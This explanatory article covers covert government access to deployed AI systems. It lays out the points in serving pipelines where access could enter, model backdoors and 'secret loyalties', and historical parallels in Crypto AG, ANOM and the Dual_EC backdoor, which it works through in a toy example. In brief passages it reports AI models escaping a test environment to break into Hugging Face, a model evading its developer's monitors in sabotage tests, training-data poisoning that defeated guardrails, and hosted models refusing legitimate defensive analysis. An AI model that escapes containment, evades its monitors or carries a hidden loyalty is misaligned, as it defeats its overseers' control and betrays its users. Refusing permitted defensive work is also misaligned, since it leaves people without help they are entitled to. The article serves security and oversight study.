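# Secret government access to deployed AI systems and their updates

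## How a deployed AI system works and where secret access could enter

An AI system is deployed once people outside the team that built it depend on it. Most deployed systems now contain a large language model, a program that produces text one small piece at a time, and people use it through a chatbot, a coding tool or another company's software. Governments depend on these systems too. *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026), a report on protecting AI models from tampering, cites an Ernst & Young figure that 64% of US federal employees use AI daily or several times a week. US intelligence and defense agencies have used Claude models, made by the company Anthropic, since November 2024, according to *Order Granting Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026), a ruling in a dispute between Anthropic and the US Department of War.

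Secret government access means that a government body, usually an intelligence agency, can read what passes through a deployed AI system or change how it behaves without the knowledge of the people who rely on it. Agencies have long done this to encryption products and commercial software. An AI system gives them more possible entry points, because its answers depend on a chain of parts with different owners, and most of those parts change often.

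### One request through a hosted chatbot

A hosted model runs on computers that its supplier owns or rents, and the user sees only an app or a web page. When someone signs in and types a question, the sign-in ties the question to an account, and so to a payment card and a history. Every later stage can therefore treat this person differently from other users. Suppliers openly make such distinctions. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), the company trained its GPT-6 Astra model so that refusals can become stricter for users it has flagged as potentially high risk.

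The question now enters the serving system, the computers and software that take a request, run the model and return its answer. The software first places a system prompt ahead of the question. These are written instructions from the supplier, or from the business whose product the user has opened, and users do not normally see them. Anyone with permission to edit the system prompt can change how the chatbot behaves for every user without altering the model. Undisclosed edits of this kind have already changed the answers of Grok, xAI's chatbot.

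Next, an input filter, often a smaller model, picks out requests the supplier does not want to serve. The filter needs the plain text of every message, so it is a natural place to block messages or to copy those that match someone's list.

A router then chooses which model and which group of machines will handle the request. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, its router picked between a fast model and a slower reasoning model for each exchange, according to a third-party summary, brainai-pro.pages.dev's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025). Two people using the same chatbot may therefore be talking to different models, and neither can easily tell. Such a router could send requests from only chosen accounts to an altered copy of a model.

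The model consists of its weights, the stored numbers that determine how it responds. To generate text, the chips calculate a probability for every possible next token (a word or part of a word), then the software draws one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. The servers hold both the weights and the conversation in memory while this happens. The security firm Eclypsium demonstrated that an attacker with access to a server's management hardware can rewrite weights in memory while the model runs, according to Scripps News' *AI hardware can be hacked so chatbots provide dangerous answers, research shows*.

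An output filter checks the answer before the user gets it. If the model works as an agent with permission to run commands or open files, its output may be an action on the user's own computer, and a corrupted action does direct damage.

The last part of the system is the log, a record of the exchange that the supplier keeps, at least for a time, to bill customers, catch abuse and find faults. An agency that only wanted to read exchanges would probably start here, since the log is searchable and includes past exchanges. Some of the software needed to read them already exists. OpenAI runs automated monitoring for misbehavior by the model on all outside use of Astra that involves tools. A government would have to redirect such a system, but that is easier than building one.

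All of these parts change while the service runs. The update channel is every route by which a new model, setting or piece of software reaches a system already in use. For a hosted chatbot, it carries new weights and changes to the system prompt, filter rules, routing tables and the compilers that translate code for the chips.

Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes in unusual detail how hard it was to notice when some of these parts went wrong. The company served Claude through its own service and through Amazon's and Google's clouds, on three families of chip. On August 5, 2025, a routing fault began to send about 0.8% of requests for one model, Sonnet 4, to servers set up for much longer texts. A routine change in how the system spread its load raised the share to 16% in the worst hour of August 31. Routing was "sticky", so a user sent to the wrong server tended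 to stay there, while others saw no problem. Two more faults, both from updates in late August, corrupted some answers, for example by inserting Thai or Chinese characters into English text.

Users complained from early August. Anthropic opened an investigation late in the month and corrected the routing on September 4. Its tests had missed the problem, in part because the model often recovers from isolated mistakes, and its privacy rules limited engineers' access to the conversations that would have shown it. These faults were accidents, and a company looking for an intruder would search differently. Still, Anthropic took about a month to fix the first of them, even with a strong commercial reason to find them and many users complaining. A secret change affecting a dozen accounts would not draw complaints on that scale.

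### Weights, training, hashes and signatures

A model's weights are billions of numbers stored in a set of files. Training determines their values. The developer starts with numbers that encode nothing useful, has the model predict the next token in a passage of real text, measures the error, and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced it. The predictions become good over trillions of tokens. Fine-tuning continues the same process on a smaller, more carefully chosen collection of text. Developers use it to make a model follow instructions, refuse certain requests or suit a particular customer.

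Nobody writes a model's behavior down as rules, so nobody can check it by reading rules. This is the main difference from ordinary software, and it makes a backdoor in the weights plausible. A backdoor is a hidden feature that gives whoever knows of it access or control that others lack. In a model, it is an altered set of weights whose output probabilities match the original's on almost all text but differ when a particular input or circumstance, called the trigger, appears. Microsoft researchers planted a backdoor by altering fewer than ten of a model's neurons, as described in Help Net Security's *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents* (2026).

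Such a change is hard to find by inspection but easy to find by comparison with the original, if someone has it. The standard tool is a hash, a short fingerprint that a fixed procedure computes from a file. The common SHA-256 procedure produces 256 bits whether the file holds one page or a trillion weights. Changing a single weight produces a completely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to construct a second file with the same hash. If two parties compute the same hash, they therefore have the same weights.

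A digital signature also shows where a file came from. The developer combines the file's hash with a secret key, and anyone with the matching public key can then confirm that the file came from the holder of the secret key and has not changed since. Banerjee and Aarne recommend both hashes and signatures against what they call a model swap, in which an attacker trains a poisoned model elsewhere and substitutes it for the real one. They want developers to sign each saved copy of a model as it moves from one stage of development to the next.

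Signatures have important limits when the suspect is a government. A valid signature is no evidence that the weights were clean when they were signed. The check still succeeds if the weights were poisoned during training, the supplier is cooperating, or an agency has stolen the signing key. A hash of the weights also does not detect changes to the system prompt or router. Users of a hosted chatbot have no file to check.

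### Downloaded models and isolated networks

Some developers publish their models' weights, so anyone with suitable hardware can run them. In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Hugging Face first tried to analyze the attack with hosted American models, but their guardrails blocked several requests because they could not distinguish defense from offense. The company then ran GLM 5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese firm Z.ai, on its own machines. It reported that none of the attacker's data or the credentials involved had left its environment, according to Mint's *OpenAI couldn't stop its own rogue AI. A Chinese model did*.

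When users run a downloaded model on their own machines, no supplier holds a log, and the model stays the same until they replace it. Outsiders can also examine the model files. A backdoor scanner that Microsoft built in 2026 needs those files, so it works on open-weight models but cannot check proprietary ones from outside, according to The Hacker News' *Microsoft Develops Scanner to Detect Backdoors in Open-Weight Large Language Models* (2026). Users still have to trust everything that happened before the download, as well as the code and hardware that run the weights afterward. Someone who fears the US government may therefore be comfortable running GLM 5.2, but someone who fears the Chinese government has to wonder how Z.ai trained it.

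A classified network is often air-gapped, meaning that it has no connection to outside systems. Thiyagu Ramasamy, Anthropic's head of public sector, swore in the lawsuit that the company cannot access, alter or shut down Claude once it runs on such a network, and the US District Court for the Northern District of California noted that the Department of War offered nothing to rebut him. Axios' *Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic told a federal appeals court the same and added that the Pentagon can test models before deploying them. The cloud provider and the department's security reviewers inspect and approve a new version before it replaces the old one, according to the summary of Ramasamy's declaration in *Anthropic vs DoW 6 the court rules*, a commentary on the case.

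This kind of isolation prevents the supplier from changing the model after delivery. A backdoor already in the weights would remain unless the reviewers' tests caught it. The government that runs the network would also still have access, because it holds the machines, the logs and the files.

### Four questions about a compromise

Covert compromise here means access to a system, or a change to it, that is hidden from the people who rely on it. This includes very different operations, which can be sorted by asking four questions.

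Secret access can be used to read a system or to change it. Reading doesn't alter the model's answers, so no test of those answers can reveal it, whereas a change leaves traces in the system's behavior or files. Security specialists make the same distinction between confidentiality, which means keeping information secret, and integrity, which means keeping data and systems uncorrupted.

If the supplier knows about the secret access, the altered version of the system arrives through the normal update channel with a genuine signature, and the people best placed to notice have reason to keep quiet. A supplier that doesn't know is itself a victim, and its security staff are on the users' side.

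A supplier's own government can use the law to make the company help and to forbid it to disclose that help. A foreign government generally has to break in, recruit an employee, or plant material in the data the developer will train on. However, it may have legal powers over any computers the supplier rents in its country.

A secret operation can change the system for all users or only for selected ones. Any curious customer might notice a change that affects everyone. A change for selected users is visible only to them, and they have nothing to compare it with unless they happen to see someone else get a different answer. The serving system can select these users by account, or a trigger in the model's weights can select them.

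### Sabotage, subversion and secret loyalty

Changes also differ in purpose. Banerjee and Aarne distinguish sabotage, which makes a model worse, from subversion, which makes it serve someone else. A sabotaged model might reason less well or waste computing power. They think performance tests would expose sabotage fairly easily, and they doubt that anyone would spend much on it until AI matters more to weapons and infrastructure.

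They divide subversion into three grades. The mildest is systematic ideological bias, such as a tilt toward the positions of the Chinese Communist Party. Because the tilt appears in every relevant conversation, an evaluator can find it by asking enough political questions, although people will disagree about which answers are neutral. A basic backdoor is harder to find because it has no effect until its trigger appears. Their example is a coding model that inserts subtle flaws when it detects that it is working on a US government project. The most serious grade is what they call a sophisticated secret loyalty, in which a model works toward an attacker's goals across many situations, without a trigger, and chooses its own methods.

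Other researchers use "secret loyalty" more broadly. Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*, apply it to any model whose outputs or actions advance a specific actor's interests without disclosure to operators, auditors or users. They contrast this with an overt loyalty, such as a directive in the developer's published specification, which the press and market participants can at least debate. Their two scales, set out in Forethought's *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties*, describe how narrow or broad the activating conditions are and how fixed or free the resulting actions are. Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, work at the narrow end. In their account, a private condition activates the loyalty, which measurably raises the probability of outputs that favor the chosen actor above a baseline.

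The two usages conflict over a model that favors some government only after it receives a password. Banerjee and Aarne would call that a backdoor, while Lamerton and Roger would call it a secret loyalty. The broader usage is more helpful because it separates what triggers a hidden behavior from whom it benefits. Under that usage, a secret loyalty is an undisclosed disposition, deliberately put into a model, to advance a particular actor's interests, with or without a trigger.

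Banerjee and Aarne judged that current models lacked the awareness and intelligence to scheme on anyone's behalf, but they expected this to change. That change may have begun. OpenAI reported in September 2026 that Astra could sometimes evade the company's internal monitors when testers asked it to carry out certain sabotage tasks. Following instructions in a test is very different from having a lasting loyalty, but concealment is one of the skills a model with such a loyalty would need.

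American procurement law covers several of these under one definition. The statute behind the Anthropic dispute, which the US District Court for the Northern District of California set out in its order, defines a supply chain risk as the risk that an adversary might sabotage a national security system, plant a harmful function in it or otherwise subvert it to spy on it, disrupt it or degrade it. This definition includes both reading and changing a system, but it excludes the customer's own government, which is not an adversary.

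### Hard cases

Borderline examples are a fair test of whether these definitions do any work.

| Case | Read or changed? | Does the supplier know? | Whose state? | Who is affected? | Covert compromise? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published policy of stricter refusals | Changed | Yes | None | Flagged users | No |
| Warrant for one user's stored logs | Read | Yes | Usually its own | One user | No, but close |
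| Secret order covering all users | Either | Yes | Usually its own | Everyone | Yes |
| Accidental bias that helps a state | Neither | Perhaps not | Any | Everyone | No |

OpenAI's rule for high-risk users changes the model's behavior for selected people, who may not know they were selected. A covert operation would share these features, but OpenAI's rule is public, so customers and critics can take it into account. An intelligence agency could turn the same mechanism into a covert compromise, without any change to the code, by secretly supplying the names to flag.

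The warrant is the hardest case to classify. It is better seen as giving the agency a record rather than access to the system, because the company hands over stored text and the service works as before for everyone, including the suspect. Read literally, though, the definition might cover it, since the access is hidden, at least for a while, from a person who relies on the system. An order does count as secret access if it requires the company to copy a user's messages as they arrive or send that user to a different model, because the company is then operating the system itself on the agency's behalf.

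A secret order covering all users is a covert compromise even if a court approved it and every official acted lawfully, because the term refers to concealment, not legality. An open order is not a covert compromise, however drastic it is. In June 2026 the US administration directed Anthropic to keep foreign nationals from using its models Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and the company disabled both for all customers to comply, according to an Associated Press report in Siasat's *Anthropic AI found vulnerabilities in US govt systems*. Everyone affected knew they had lost access, and more than 100 security specialists signed a letter of protest.

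A model trained on one country's censored press may repeat that government's line even though nobody arranged it, and its answers could be identical to those of a deliberately poisoned model. The definitions separate these cases by what people did and intended, which output tests cannot reveal. Investigators would need training records or a witness. A government that merely notices the bias and benefits from it has not compromised the model, but one that quietly asks the supplier to leave the bias in has done so.

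### Publicly confirmed cases

No public record up to early December 2026 confirms that a government has secretly read or altered a deployed frontier model, meaning one of the most capable general-purpose models of its time. The closest known incidents each lack an essential element of such a case. The absence of a confirmed case is only limited reassurance, because a successful operation would leave no public record and a supplier under a secrecy order could not disclose it.

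Banerjee and Aarne write that attacks on the integrity of AI are already happening, citing DeepSeek R1, a Chinese model. In 2025 a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator placed text in public code repositories that the model later trained on, which let users get around its guardrails. This altered the model, but it was the work of one individual. In September 2026 US agencies accused six China-based firms of industrial-scale distillation, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026). Distillation means questioning a model at length and training another on its answers, which copies the original's abilities without changing it. The newsletter *First Publicly Confirmed Threat Actor Targeting AI Systems* describes two internet addresses that began probing more than 73 model endpoints on December 28, 2025, apparently looking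 for badly configured servers, but does not tie them to a government.

The laboratory work shows that these attacks are possible, but not that anyone has used them. Microsoft has not seen attackers use its neuron-editing method, according to Help Net Security. Eclypsium believes that China, Russia or the United States could carry out its memory attack against a chosen user. The firm demonstrated the attack on equipment from the chipmaker Nvidia, which replies that strong memory protections block it.

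It is also unclear whether the leading suppliers could keep out a capable state. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*, relays a Financial Times report that OpenAI and Anthropic are at or just below level 3 on a five-level security scale from the research institute RAND, which is enough to stop criminals but not skilled government hackers. This account is second-hand, and Anthropic objects that RAND made the assessments without access to its internal systems. But Anthropic's August risk report described state attackers who use previously unknown software flaws as "out of scope" for its current safeguards.

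## Secret control of a supplier: Crypto AG and ANOM

An intelligence agency that secretly owns a supplier does not have to break into the supplier's systems or order it to help. The best-documented case is Crypto AG, a Swiss company that made cipher machines, which scramble messages so that only someone with the right key can read them. The US Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) and West Germany's foreign intelligence service, the BND, bought the company in 1970, and the CIA kept it until 2018.

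### From a handshake to ownership

Boris Hagelin, a Swedish engineer, made his fortune by licensing a portable cipher machine to the US Army in the Second World War. After the war, most countries used his equipment, and American codebreakers could read the messages it encrypted. His next design, the CX-52, threatened to end that access. Crypto Museum's *Operation RUBICON*, a history by two researchers who advised the journalists who exposed the Crypto AG affair, describes the long negotiations that followed.

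William Friedman, an American codebreaker and friend of Hagelin's, proposed in 1950 that Hagelin sell only machines whose messages the United States could read, in return for $700,000. American officials rejected the plan because they did not trust Hagelin, but he acted as if they had accepted it. He passed on details of his customers and in 1952 sent Friedman a nearly finished CX-52 to examine. According to the National Security Archive, a research institute in Washington, the CIA's own history calls this a "handshake deal". In 1953 the two sides agreed, again not in writing, that the United States would have the first chance to buy the company.

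Hagelin and the CIA made a written contract in November 1960. Hagelin remained the owner and could sell anything to NATO countries, Switzerland and Sweden, but a list determined what he could sell to other countries. He received $600,000 for lost sales and $75,000 a year as a consultant. In 1967 the French and German services offered to buy him out. The CIA and the BND bought the company together in June 1970, without the French, for 25 million Swiss francs, or about $7 million.

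A chain of intermediaries hid the new owners. Crypto AG belonged to a Liechtenstein entity with bearer shares, which belong to whoever holds the certificates. The law firm that fronted for it knew only of a German trust company. The trust company believed it was acting for a German government property office and knew nothing of the CIA.

The BND left at the end of 1993. It feared exposure, the company had stopped making money, and the Americans kept wanting to read the messages of Germany's European partners. The CIA became sole owner on June 30, 1994. It broke up the company in 2018, when new owners took over the international business and former managers took the Swiss part.

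### Ciphers built to be broken

Crypto AG's electronic machines used shift registers. A shift register is a row of cells that each hold one bit, a 0 or a 1. The secret key sets the starting bits. At each step, the circuit outputs the bit at one end, shifts the others along one place, and fills the empty cell with the sum of the bits in certain cells, counting 1 + 1 as 0. The machine adds this stream of output bits to the message, bit by bit. A receiver with the same key generates the same stream and removes it to recover the message.

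A single register is easy to break. If it has *n* cells, its output depends on *n* starting bits and on which of the *n* cells feed the sum. Eavesdroppers who learn 2*n* consecutive bits of the stream, or 32 bits for 16 cells, can usually solve a set of linear equations and predict the rest. They can get these bits by guessing part of a message, such as a standard greeting, and subtracting it from what they intercepted. Designers make this harder by combining several registers so that the equations aren't linear, and the cipher's strength depends on how they combine them.

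That choice gave the agencies an opportunity to weaken the machines. Peter Jenks of the National Security Agency (NSA), the US codebreaking service, designed registers whose output looked random but which the NSA could exploit. The weakness made messages easier to break, but the NSA still had to intercept them and run them through expensive computers. Only one machine, a voice encryptor, sent out its key, hidden in the opening signal of each transmission.

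This also meant that any sufficiently skilled codebreaker could exploit the weakness, and the Dutch, Swedish, Danish and French services all read Crypto AG traffic. By contrast, only the holder of a secret number could exploit the weakness in Dual_EC, a later random number generator.

The company's engineers mostly did not know where these designs came from. The German cipher authority passed its wishes to the electronics company Siemens, which sat on an advisory board at Crypto AG. The NSA worked through a CIA cover company, Intercom Associates, which sent consultants to Switzerland and supplied algorithms to the American manufacturer Motorola. Motorola's chief executive knew the designs came from the NSA and CIA but believed Siemens owned Crypto AG.

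Crypto AG sold encryption of different strengths to different customers. The agencies called a machine "readable" if they could break it, and some models came in both readable and secure versions. The NSA and CIA also agreed to rewrite the manuals so that different customers would get different instructions for using the same machine safely. At first all NATO members could buy secure equipment, but the NSA gradually excluded Italy, Spain, Greece, Portugal, Türkiye and Belgium, over German objections.

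### How much the agencies read

More than 120 countries bought Crypto AG machines, according to *How did US and Germany spy on world leaders?* (Nehring, 2020). The Soviet Union and China never bought them. The leaked documents identify 62 countries and the United Nations as targets.

In 1977 the NSA was reading about 57% of the enciphered messages it intercepted, and it estimated that without Crypto AG the share would have been 29% or less. By 1980 it could read 96% of the traffic it intercepted from electronic machines the agencies had influenced, compared with about 7% from new machines made by Gretag, a Swiss competitor outside their control. Gizmodo reports, citing a published page of the CIA's history, that the operation supplied roughly 40% of American intelligence's intercepts of foreign governments in the 1980s, and 90% of West Germany's.

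Much of this comes from the agencies' own account of a success they were proud of. GPDel's *Fall Crypto AG* (2020), the report of the Swiss parliamentary committee that oversees intelligence, accepts the CIA history as authentic but finds factual errors in its statements about Switzerland. The comparison with Gretag is still good evidence that rigging mattered, because the same codebreakers did much worse against a company they did not control.

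### Engineers, customers and a salesman

Governments repeatedly found weaknesses in Crypto AG's machines. Italy and Egypt had found flaws in one machine by 1976. In 1978, officials in Belgrade showed two Crypto AG employees how they had broken another. The Argentine navy found a weakness in 1979 and accepted a repair on condition that Crypto AG keep the flaw secret from Argentina's neighbors, because the navy hoped to read their messages.

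Some repairs made the ciphers too strong for the NSA to break. After Peter Frutiger, the head of research, replaced a cipher that the Syrian army had found to be weak, the NSA could no longer read Syrian traffic. Heinz Wagner, the chief executive, fired him in March 1977. The NSA and CIA had opposed the firing because they thought Frutiger would be more dangerous as an angry former employee. In a 2020 interview, Frutiger said instead that he had knowingly worked with the agencies and left for reasons of conscience.

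Frutiger took his accusations to the Swiss federal police in 1977, the year he left the company. The army's signals office recommended testing a machine that the company had sold abroad, but did not obtain one until 1982. A year later it reported that it could neither prove nor rule out manipulation, although the circuit did not match the user documentation. The police never opened a criminal case.

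Jürg Spörndli, another engineer, found in 1979 that 100 characters of known text were enough to break the HC-500 series, the company's flagship. The NSA designed a replacement cipher, and Mengia Caflisch, a recent hire at the company, soon broke that too. She also designed a data encryptor that the NSA could not read. By the time the agencies had a weaker chip ready, 50 secure units were in production. The agencies allowed them to be sold because the buyers were banks.

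The owners had learned that engineers who didn't know the machines were deliberately weakened would keep fixing the flaws, so they looked for a mathematician willing to help them. Kjell-Ove Widman, a Swedish professor, joined around 1980. He weakened his colleagues' secure designs so that messages encrypted with them could be read, and he used his academic standing to reassure customers. After the Falklands War of 1982, Argentina concluded that its enemies had broken its codes. Widman blamed an old analog voice scrambler and insisted that the digital machines were safe, and Argentina kept buying them.

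The most serious threat to the secret came from Hans Bühler, one of Crypto AG's leading salesmen, who knew nothing about it. Iranian authorities arrested him in March 1992 and held him for about nine months on charges that included spying. The BND secretly provided the $1 million for his bail after the White House refused to let the CIA pay half. Crypto AG dismissed him soon after his return, and he began telling journalists that German and American intelligence were behind the company.

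The Swiss police questioned him and 20 other people connected with the company in 1994. Only two could describe any alleged manipulation of machines; the others had heard rumors. The company's ownership could be traced only as far as a Liechtenstein foundation with German capital.

In December 1995 *The Baltimore Sun* published the minutes of a 1975 meeting at Motorola that an NSA cryptographer had attended with Crypto AG staff. In 1996 *Der Spiegel* published testimony from a former employee. The chief executive called the allegations "pure invention", and the company stayed in business for more than 20 years afterwards. Crypto Museum attributes the company's decline to cheap encryption software and the internet, which made specialised machines less important.

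### The 2020 disclosures and the Swiss inquiry

On February 11, 2020, the German broadcaster ZDF, *The Washington Post* and Swiss television revealed Crypto AG's ownership. They had obtained a 96-page CIA history and an oral history by German intelligence officers. Bernd Schmidbauer, a former minister in the German chancellery, confirmed the operation. The governments whose messages the agencies had read said little, and Swissinfo suggests that any comment would have meant admitting their own negligence.

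The GPDel published its findings that November. Switzerland's foreign intelligence service had known since autumn 1993 that foreign agencies owned Crypto AG and that the company exported weak machines, but it did not warn anyone. It collected technical details and customer lists so that it could break the ciphers itself, and later did so with American consent. The committee concluded that the Swiss authorities shared responsibility for what the company did because the Swiss and American services were acting by agreement.

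Only the head of the service and one or two colleagues knew at any one time. When the police investigated in 1994, the service told them it had no evidence that foreign agencies were behind the company. In 2017 the director of its successor refused to accept a written briefing, and no defense minister learned of the matter until 2019. The committee found that Swiss law allowed the service to work with a foreign agency in using a Swiss company to spy abroad, but that the service had no right to keep the decision from ministers. The Local (2020) quotes parliament's conclusion that the government "carries some of the responsibility".

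### ANOM, a phone service run by the FBI

ANOM was an encrypted phone service that the US Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) secretly ran for criminals until June 2021. It began after the authorities closed a similar service, Phantom Secure, in 2018. A developer working on a successor offered it to the FBI in the hope of a lighter sentence.

An FBI agent's affidavit, unsealed in June 2021, describes how ANOM worked. The FBI, the Australian police and the developer built in a master key that invisibly attached to every message. Phones outside the United States also sent a hidden copy of each message to a server where investigators could decrypt it, so they did not have to break the encryption or intercept the messages separately.

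The developer sold the phones through distributors who already trusted him. More customers came when other services closed. According to the affidavit, the number of active users rose from about 3,000 to about 9,000 after US prosecutors charged the head of a competitor, Sky Global, in March 2021.

When the US Department of Justice announced the operation on June 8, 2021, it said ANOM had supplied more than 12,000 devices to over 300 criminal groups in more than 100 countries. Investigators had collected 27 million messages, and police had made more than 800 arrests.

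The FBI wanted its control of ANOM to become public. Prosecutors needed the messages as evidence, and the affidavit lists shaking confidence in the whole encrypted phone industry among the operation's goals. The CIA had no comparable reason ever to reveal its role in Crypto AG, because it needed customers to keep trusting the company. ANOM's prompt exposure is therefore poor evidence that a secretly owned AI service would also come to light.

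### Would secret ownership work for AI?

Both operations depended on customers having few safe alternatives. Crypto AG was the preferred supplier to 80–90% of the world market at its height, and Western agencies owned or influenced most of its competitors. When one competitor, Gretag, refused to cooperate, the agencies tried to buy it and spread damaging stories about its machines.

The market for the most capable hosted AI models is also concentrated, with OpenAI, Anthropic and Google in the lead. But no single agency controls both the American and the Chinese suppliers, and most customers can switch more easily than a foreign ministry could replace the cipher machines in all its embassies. Open-weight models offer an alternative to these suppliers, as Gretag once did to Crypto AG, but nobody can buy back a file that thousands of people have copied. An agency could still try to scare customers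 away from open-weight models, and such a campaign would be hard to tell from honest warnings because a downloaded model can contain a backdoor.

Customers of hosted AI are less able to inspect the product than Crypto AG's government customers, who could at least take a cipher machine apart. The GPDel thinks the Crypto AG machines that Switzerland itself used were always secure, and it stresses that Swiss officials could examine them and influence their design. But another Swiss company sold the Swiss government insecure equipment. Crypto Museum identifies it as Omnisec, which the CIA also owned.

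Users of a hosted chatbot have no device or model weights to examine, and the supplier already receives every message in readable form. A secret owner of the supplier could read those messages without weakening a cipher, as the FBI did with ANOM. The flaw in the HC-500 could be demonstrated with 100 characters of text. Users can examine a model with open weights, but nobody has an equally simple test for an unknown backdoor in one.

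A neutral reputation helped Crypto AG sell to countries that would never have bought cipher machines from the CIA. The leading AI developers don't have this advantage, because foreign governments know they are American or Chinese. These developers would also be very hard to buy in secret. Crypto AG cost about $7 million, while the leading American developers are worth hundreds of billions of dollars and have large outside investors who would want to know the buyer's identity.

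A more realistic target would be a smaller company, such as one in a neutral country that sells "private" access to other developers' models. It would see all its customers' messages, and a few million dollars might be enough to start one. ANOM also shows that a service can gain trust through the good reputation of the people who recommend it.

The last condition is that few people know. An obvious objection is that someone at an AI company would surely notice and speak out, since these companies employ thousands of engineers and researchers who understand the product, talk to colleagues elsewhere and often change jobs.

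Crypto AG's engineers understood ciphers very well. Several of them found the weaknesses, and some went to the police or the press. The secret still survived for almost 50 years because the weaknesses didn't show who owned the company, and only a handful of people had evidence of that. This suggests that keeping such an operation secret depends on how many employees must know about it for it to work, which in turn depends on what the owner wants.

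Copying messages might require only a few people with access to the logs, which most researchers would never have a reason to check. Changing a model is riskier because someone in on the secret would have to put the hidden behavior into each new model, or make sure it survived retraining, while colleagues who knew nothing about it tested the result. Crypto AG's owners had to keep undoing their own engineers' improvements, and AI developers replace their models far more often than Crypto AG replaced its machines.

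## Weaknesses only their designer can use: the Dual_EC generator

Exploiting the flaw in the random number generator Dual_EC_DRBG (Dual_EC) requires a secret number that the designer can choose in advance and that nobody else has a practical way to find. The flaw is therefore of no use to rival codebreakers, unlike the weak ciphers in Crypto AG's machines. The NSA designed Dual_EC, and the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) included it in a standard in June 2006.

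### Why encryption needs unpredictable numbers

When a browser opens a secure connection to a server, the two need a new secret key that no eavesdropper can guess. They also exchange nonces, which are numbers that each side uses only once and sends unencrypted. Each side usually uses one random number generator for both.

Computers can collect only a little true randomness from physical events. A generator stretches it into a long stream by keeping an internal number, the state, and changing that number at every step by a fixed rule. Anyone who learns the state can therefore calculate every later output, including the keys. The state must stay secret even from people who see some of the output, because the nonces are sent unencrypted.

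Few programmers design their own random number generators. *Dual EC* (Bernstein, Lange and Niederhagen, 2015) describes a chain in which cryptographers design generators, standards bodies pick some of them, programmers build those into software libraries, and companies use the libraries in products. A flaw in the design can therefore end up in the products of companies that have never heard of the generator.

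### How Dual_EC works

In cryptography, an elliptic curve is a set of points (x, y) that satisfy a certain equation, where x and y are whole numbers below a large prime. Any two points can be added by a rule that always gives another point on the curve. Adding s copies of a point P gives the point sP. A computer can calculate sP quickly even when s has 256 bits, but nobody has published a practical way to find s from P and sP.

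Dual_EC has two fixed, public points, P and Q. Write x(P) for the x-coordinate of P. Starting from state s₀, the generator calculates a new state and then an output:

s₁ = x(s₀P)

r₁ = x(s₁Q)

The generator drops the first 16 of the 256 bits of r₁ and outputs the other 240 bits (30 bytes). For more output, it repeats this with s₂ = x(s₁P) and r₂ = x(s₂Q).

There is always some number d for which P = dQ. A designer can choose d first and calculate Q to match, but to find d, an outsider who has only P and Q would have to solve the hard problem that elliptic-curve cryptography relies on.

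Suppose someone who knows d sees r₁ in full. Since r₁ is the x-coordinate of the point s₁Q, they can use the curve's equation to find the y-coordinate, apart from a plus or minus sign that makes no difference here. Multiplying this point by d gives d(s₁Q) = s₁(dQ) = s₁P. The x-coordinate of s₁P is s₂, the generator's next state, so they can compute every later output from a single one.

The 16 dropped bits barely slow this down, because they leave only 2¹⁶ = 65,536 possible values of r₁. An ordinary computer can try them all, checking each against the generator's next output. If the attacker sees only 28 bytes, there are 2³² possibilities, about 4.3 billion, which is still manageable. With fewer than about 26 bytes, the search becomes impractical.

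### A toy version

The same trick works with powers of ordinary numbers instead of multiples of points. In this example, all arithmetic is modulo 23, keeping only the remainder after division by 23. Let Q = 5 and d = 3. Then P = 5³ = 125, which leaves a remainder of 10. The generator starts in state 4.

| Step | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| New state | 10⁴ | 18 |
| Output | 5¹⁸ | 6 |
| Following state | 10¹⁸ | 9 |
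| Following output | 5⁹ | 11 |

An eavesdropper who knows that d is 3 sees the output 6 and calculates 6³ = 216. Dividing 216 by 23 leaves a remainder of 9, which is the next state. The eavesdropper then divides 5⁹ by 23 and gets the remainder 11, which is the next output, before the generator produces it.

The attack works the same way when the generator drops bits. In five binary digits, 6 is 00110. If the generator hides the first digit, the eavesdropper sees 0110, which could be 6 or 22. Cubing 22 gives a state of 22 and predicts a next output of 1, while cubing 6 predicts 11. The next output shows which guess was right.

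Here an outsider can find d by trying the powers of 5 in turn (5, 2, then 10). On the real curve, d has about 2²⁵⁶ possible values, and the best published methods would need roughly 2¹²⁸ steps to find it.

### From a committee draft to a default setting

In October 2004 John Kelsey of NIST, one of the standard's two listed authors, emailed Don Johnson, who had presented Dual_EC at a NIST workshop, to ask where Q came from. Johnson replied that Q was essentially the public key for some random private key. That private key is the information needed to use the backdoor. He added that Q could have come from an open procedure, but that the NSA had rejected this and told him not to discuss it publicly.

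Niels Ferguson of Microsoft reported the attack to a standards committee in 2005, according to Kelsey. The NSA answered that it had generated the points in a "secure, classified way" and that other users could reasonably make their own. NIST added instructions for doing so but advised against it, and a product with its own points could not get the certification that government buyers look for.

The generator was also thousands of times slower than the alternatives, and researchers showed in 2006 that its output was measurably biased. Releasing far fewer bits at each step would have reduced the bias and closed the backdoor, but NIST published the standard without that change.

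Two cryptographers at the Canadian company Certicom had also found the backdoor by January 2005 and applied for a patent on ways to use and avoid it. The US patent office asked defense agencies whether to keep the application secret, and the NSA recommended against secrecy. A full explanation was online by July 2006, but hardly anyone noticed. Publication did not help anyone else exploit the flaw, since they would still have needed d.

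People did notice the warning in August 2007, when Shumow and Ferguson presented the attack at a cryptography conference in *On the Possibility of a Back Door*. They objected that the standard did not state how Q had been derived, but they did not claim that the NSA had kept d. That November, Schneier argued in *The Strange Story of Dual_EC_DRBG* (2007) that the generator made no engineering sense because it was too slow for anyone to choose willingly. NIST replied to him that it had no evidence that anyone had the secret numbers, and kept Dual_EC in the standard.

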